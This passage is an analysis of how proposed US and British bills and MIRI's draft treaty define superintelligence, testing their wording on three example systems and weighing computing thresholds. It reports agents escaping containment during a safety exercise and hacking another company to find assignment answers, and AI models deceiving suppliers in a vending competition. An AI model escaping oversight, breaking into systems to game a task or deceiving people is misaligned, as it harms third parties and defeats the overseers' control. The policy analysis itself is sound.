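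Narayanan and Kapoor take inequality and the concentration of power very seriously but doubt that they threaten humanity's survival. Yet they agree with Kulveit and colleagues that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, the person either approves decisions without really checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They rely instead on audits, monitoring and regulation to keep people in charge, so their optimism depends on those methods staying competitive too.

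For any of this to be a permanent catastrophe, people must also be unable to reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires both that people lose influence and that they permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. Voters who regretted automating their government could meet only the first condition if they were still able to elect someone to undo the automation.

Superior thinking may still matter later in this process, even if it played no part in starting it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the usual checks on authority all depend on people being able to understand what the authority is doing. Courts, regulators and voters can normally correct each other's mistakes. If none of them could understand an AI's reasons without asking an AI, those checks would start to fail together, and people who wanted their influence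 back might not be able to tell which decisions had taken it away.

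## How bills and treaties define superintelligence

Since 2025, legislators and campaigners in the United States and Britain have been writing superintelligence into bills, and MIRI has drafted a treaty. None of these texts is yet law. Courts and regulators need a definition they can apply, so it has to be more precise than a philosopher's "far above the human level". A judge who might send an engineer to prison has to decide whether a particular system counts as superintelligence.

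### What the texts require

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets three conditions that an AI must meet to count as superintelligence. The first is that it can work effectively on its own for long stretches, in open-ended settings and toward broad objectives, which resembles success at goals. The second is that it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. This tests thinking, but at a much lower level than Good or Bostrom had in mind. The third concerns power, and requires that the AI could potentially change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

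The definition also covers an AI that someone could easily modify to meet the conditions, so a developer couldn't avoid it by leaving out a browser that any customer could add. But meeting the definition would have few consequences, because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose staff would help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation.

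Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban. They offer two alternative tests, one of thinking and one of power, and their wording changed during September 2026. In their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an AI qualified if it could match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could take power away from humanity, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The press release for the same announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

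Both tests were stricter by the time Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. According to their release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, an AI now has to exceed human performance across most domains, or be able to destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". The earlier wording, which included "undermining", could have covered far weaker systems, such as a propaganda system that might undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it.

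The British bill defines superintelligence by power and has no test of thinking. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. As with other definitions based on power, whether a system qualifies depends partly on how good the country's defences are. Bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, and Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support this one.

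MIRI's treaty combines thinking and power differently. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines a superintelligence as an AI whose thinking is superhuman enough for it to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The power has to come from the thinking, so an AI that could destroy humanity only because someone had put it in charge of nuclear missiles would not qualify.

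The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal from October 2025, defines superintelligence by thinking alone, as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a prohibition on development until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support, as quoted in a draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026). Its signatories could agree on a direction without settling borderline cases because the appeal is not legally binding.

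A law also needs its own definition because politicians use the word "superintelligence" in other ways. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. Trump said the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. If officials follow the instruction, "super intelligence" in a federal document could refer to any AI system, including simple ones such as spam filters.

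### Three cases

The table compares the texts by applying them to three systems. The first is a frontier model of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The second is an imaginary narrow system that can design a virus that could cause a pandemic but can do little else. The third is an imaginary workforce of a million AI agents, each about as able as an average person, that runs a country's electricity, water and payments. Lawyers could dispute several of the verdicts in the table.

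| Text | Frontier model | Virus designer | Million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Arguable | No | Yes, if they can modify themselves to escape control |
| Sanders and Casar, early summary | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar release, 23 September | Depends on which humans it has to exceed | Probably not, but banned separately | Only if they could disempower people |
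| ControlAI's British bill | Probably not | Probably not, but building it could be a crime | Probably |
| MIRI's draft treaty | No | No | No, unless they count as one superhuman mind |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | No | No |

For the frontier model, most of the uncertainty comes from the phrase "match or exceed". Suppose a model does better than the average person at 40 tasks out of 100, equally well at 20 and worse at 40. It matches or exceeds people at 60 tasks, which meets the cognitive condition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and surely counts as a "broad range" under the early Sanders–Casar summary. But it exceeds people at only 40, so it fails the later wording, which requires exceeding them across most domains.

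The result changes again if the model is compared with the best expert in each task. The same model might then be ahead at 15 tasks, level at 5 and behind at 80. It would fail both tests that require "most" domains, though someone could still call 20 tasks a broad range. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Sanders–Casar summaries refer only to "human" performance, so a regulator or court would have to choose between the average person and the best expert.

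A court would also have to decide what counts as a domain. GPT-5 got full marks in only two of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use, but a recent model would do much better on a list of mostly exams and programming tasks. The early Sanders–Casar wording could therefore plausibly have banned products that people were already using. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that the bill as introduced would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, which leaves open whether it would prohibit the strongest ones.

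The other two conditions in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill make it harder for a frontier model to qualify. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a week, and Andon Labs' agent has run a shop for months. But the bill requires an AI to operate "effectively", and the shop loses money.

The bill's condition about escaping control is harder to apply. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The agents clearly got around human oversight, but they did it by breaking into other computers, whereas the bill requires an AI that could escape by modifying or enhancing its own functions. A lawyer could argue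 that gaining internet access enhances an agent's functions, and the bill's "potentially" and "could plausibly" would help that argument.

### What "and" and "or" change

Adding a condition to a definition with "and" can only narrow the set of systems it covers, while "or" can only widen it. If the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had used "or", long autonomous operation alone would have been enough, and an agent that ran a successful vending-machine business for a year might have counted as a superintelligence.

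The Sanders–Casar bill joins its cognitive and power tests with "or", so it can cover a dangerous system that isn't clever in general. The million average agents match people but don't exceed them, so they fail the later cognitive test. They might still pass the power test, because agents that control electricity and payments could perhaps overthrow a government. If the bill required both tests, it would not cover them.

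But "or" also means that each test has to justify a ban by itself. The cognitive test would ban a system that outthought everyone, even if it ran on a sealed computer and only proved theorems. Sanders and Casar might accept this, since they doubt that anyone could keep such a system sealed. Someone who believes that superior thinking rarely brings power would object that this bans a useful tool, and would prefer "and", so that a ban required a system to meet both tests.

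ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an emergency. It defines superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Because the definition requires all three, an AI that could cut off Britain's electricity and evade its operators, without affecting any other country, would not qualify.

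The virus designer is a hard case for every definition because it needs humans to make and release the virus. Even the power test in the Sanders–Casar bill probably doesn't cover it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill applies to a system that can plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors deal with the virus designer separately, by also banning "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

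This list fills the gap but may be too broad. All three models in Andon Labs' vending competition deceived their suppliers, so a ban on any AI with the capacity to deceive might cover most systems now on sale. The bill's effect on existing products may depend more on how regulators interpret the list than on the definition of superintelligence.

The British bill names four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology, including biological weapons. Trying to improve one of these skills in an AI system counts as helping to develop a superintelligence, and carries a sentence of up to life in prison. A company that deliberately built a better AI system for designing viruses could commit this offence even if the system was far from superintelligent.

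However, a system has a precursor skill only if it can use the skill "independently", with no meaningful human direction. A system that directs people in a laboratory would qualify, but one that a skilled terrorist directs might not, even though the terrorist could be just as dangerous.

Whether the million agents meet these definitions depends largely on whether they count as one system. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", so a million copies of one model would presumably be a single system, while a million agents from ten companies would not. MIRI's definition requires superhuman thinking, which no single agent has, though the whole workforce might have it in Bostrom's collective sense. The British definition fits the agents best, since they could switch off the power to police stations. But the British bill refers to a system's "capabilities",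 and someone could object that the agents control the grid only because they have access to it.

### Why drafters count computation

A developer can't confidently predict before training whether a model will meet any of these definitions. *If Anyone Builds It* gives this as the main reason for limiting computation, although it describes limits based on what the finished system can do as preferable. A company can estimate the number of arithmetic operations before it starts training, because it has to plan how many chips it will use and for how long. An inspector can check the estimate against the chips and the electricity used.

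A numerical limit lets people obey the law without deciding what superintelligence is, which matters most where the penalty is prison. An engineer can find out whether a training run will exceed 10²⁶ operations, but not whether the resulting model could overthrow a government.

Arms-control treaties offer precedents for limits based on measurable quantities. In 1922 the naval powers agreed to limit the displacement of their warships, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Neither quantity was a precise measure of danger, but governments could negotiate over displacement and explosive yield more easily than over which weapons were too threatening.

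Three of the proposals use computing thresholds, and they are far apart.

| Proposal | Threshold, in operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ | Developer must join the testing programme, and pays at least $1 million a day for failing to |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ | Development stops until new safety rules are in place |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ for training, 10²³ for later modification | Banned, with possible exceptions |

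The Sanders–Casar figure comes from Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The treaty also requires governments to report training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before the runs begin, but it doesn't regulate smaller ones.

MIRI's limits on training and on hardware support each other. The treaty would let people keep unmonitored clusters of chips with no more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, two years to reach 10²⁴ and two hundred years to reach 10²⁶. Someone who wanted to break the training limit secretly would need either many more chips, which inspectors might find, or a long time.

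### Where the count goes wrong

The number of training operations is a poor guide to capability when training methods improve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have imposed no duties on Anthropic for those models, however capable they were.

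The problem already existed when the senators introduced their bill. *If Anyone Builds It* gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example of a model near the state of the art in August 2025, and puts its training at 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than one-thirtieth of the bill's threshold.

As training methods improve, a fixed computing threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in a little over four. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it. MIRI's treaty would let the head of a new international agency change the limits immediately for thirty days, but any longer change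 would need a council's agreement. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. This would slow the fall in computing needs, but governments would have to enforce limits on research as well as on chips.

Kaplan added that public estimates of how much computing Anthropic used had typically been too high. Outsiders who relied on them could have wrongly thought that a model was above the threshold. Therefore, mainly people with access to the company's records or chips can check the count, and a law that uses it needs inspectors with a right to that access.

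A regulator would also learn little about the two imaginary systems from their training computation. A specialised biology model may need far less training than a general chatbot, so the virus designer could stay below all three thresholds. Even if it exceeded 10²² operations and its developer had to report it under MIRI's treaty, someone would still have to recognise what it could do. The million agents could all be copies of one modest model, which takes the same number of operations to train however many copies its owner later runs.

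Developers can also avoid a limit by shifting computation to another stage of development. A company could train a model with slightly fewer operations than the law allows and then improve it in a second round of training. MIRI's draft addresses this by setting a lower limit for modifying existing models than for training new ones. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts the computing used to train a system but doesn't specify whether that includes running an older model to write the new system's training examples.

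### The case for a crude threshold

A threshold's errors matter less if it decides only which systems officials examine. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a harmless model above 10²⁶ operations would have to go through testing, and its developer would lose time and some secrecy. The testers would look for actual dangers, such as whether the model deceives its operators or could help an enemy build weapons. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* supports the bill because the government would see the most advanced systems before the public could use them.

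This is a good argument for using computation to select systems for testing, but a weak one for setting the threshold at 10²⁶. A missed system could do far more harm than an unnecessary test, so the threshold should be low, even if that means testing many models that turn out to be safe. Kaplan's figures show that a threshold of 10²⁶ misses important models. A threshold of 10²⁴ would catch far more, but officials would have many models to test, since 50 to 100 had already exceeded that level by mid-2025.

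MIRI's treaty needs a stronger defence because it would ban even a harmless model above its limit unless two-thirds of the council voted for an exception. MIRI accepts this because it thinks a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. Someone who considers that outcome very unlikely will find the limit much too strict, even if they agree that computation is the easiest thing to count.

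### Alternatives to training computation

ControlAI's bill sets no computing threshold for training. It would require chip and cloud providers that the government designates to record who uses their computing, how much they use and for what purpose. A large workforce of agents uses a lot of computing while it runs, so these records could reveal the million agents, which a limit on training would miss.

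The bill would also require developers to take precautions against improving the four precursor skills, for example by filtering their training data. An improvement is "material" if a qualified expert would consider it a meaningful increase. This standard is more closely related to the danger than a count of operations is, but it is harder to assess in advance and to separate from ordinary progress. A model that gets better at fixing software will usually get better at breaking into it. A model that earns twice as much in a simulated vending business has arguably improved at acquiring money. The bill acknowledges that skills can spread in this way and requires the government to write rules about it, but those rules might restrict almost any better general model.

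A law could also target automated AI research. ControlAI's bill makes it a crime in itself, and Casar says the American bill also targets AI that builds more advanced AI without human input. A ban on the activity could apply before anyone knew how capable the resulting system would be, and it would not weaken as training became cheaper. But AI companies already use AI throughout their research, so a court would have to decide how much a person must contribute. The British bill requires a person to approve the AI's objectives and methods before each important stage, but a researcher might technically satisfy that rule by approving plans without reading them.

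A legislature could also set the threshold at a score on a capability index, but only a finished model has a score, and its developer might try to keep the score down. Testing at intervals during training would give earlier warning. MIRI's treaty lets inspectors ask for copies of a partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities worry them.

Lawmakers would need rules about biological skills to address the AI that designs viruses, and rules about who may put AI in charge of essential services to address the million agents. They could pass both without first deciding whether either system is superintelligent.
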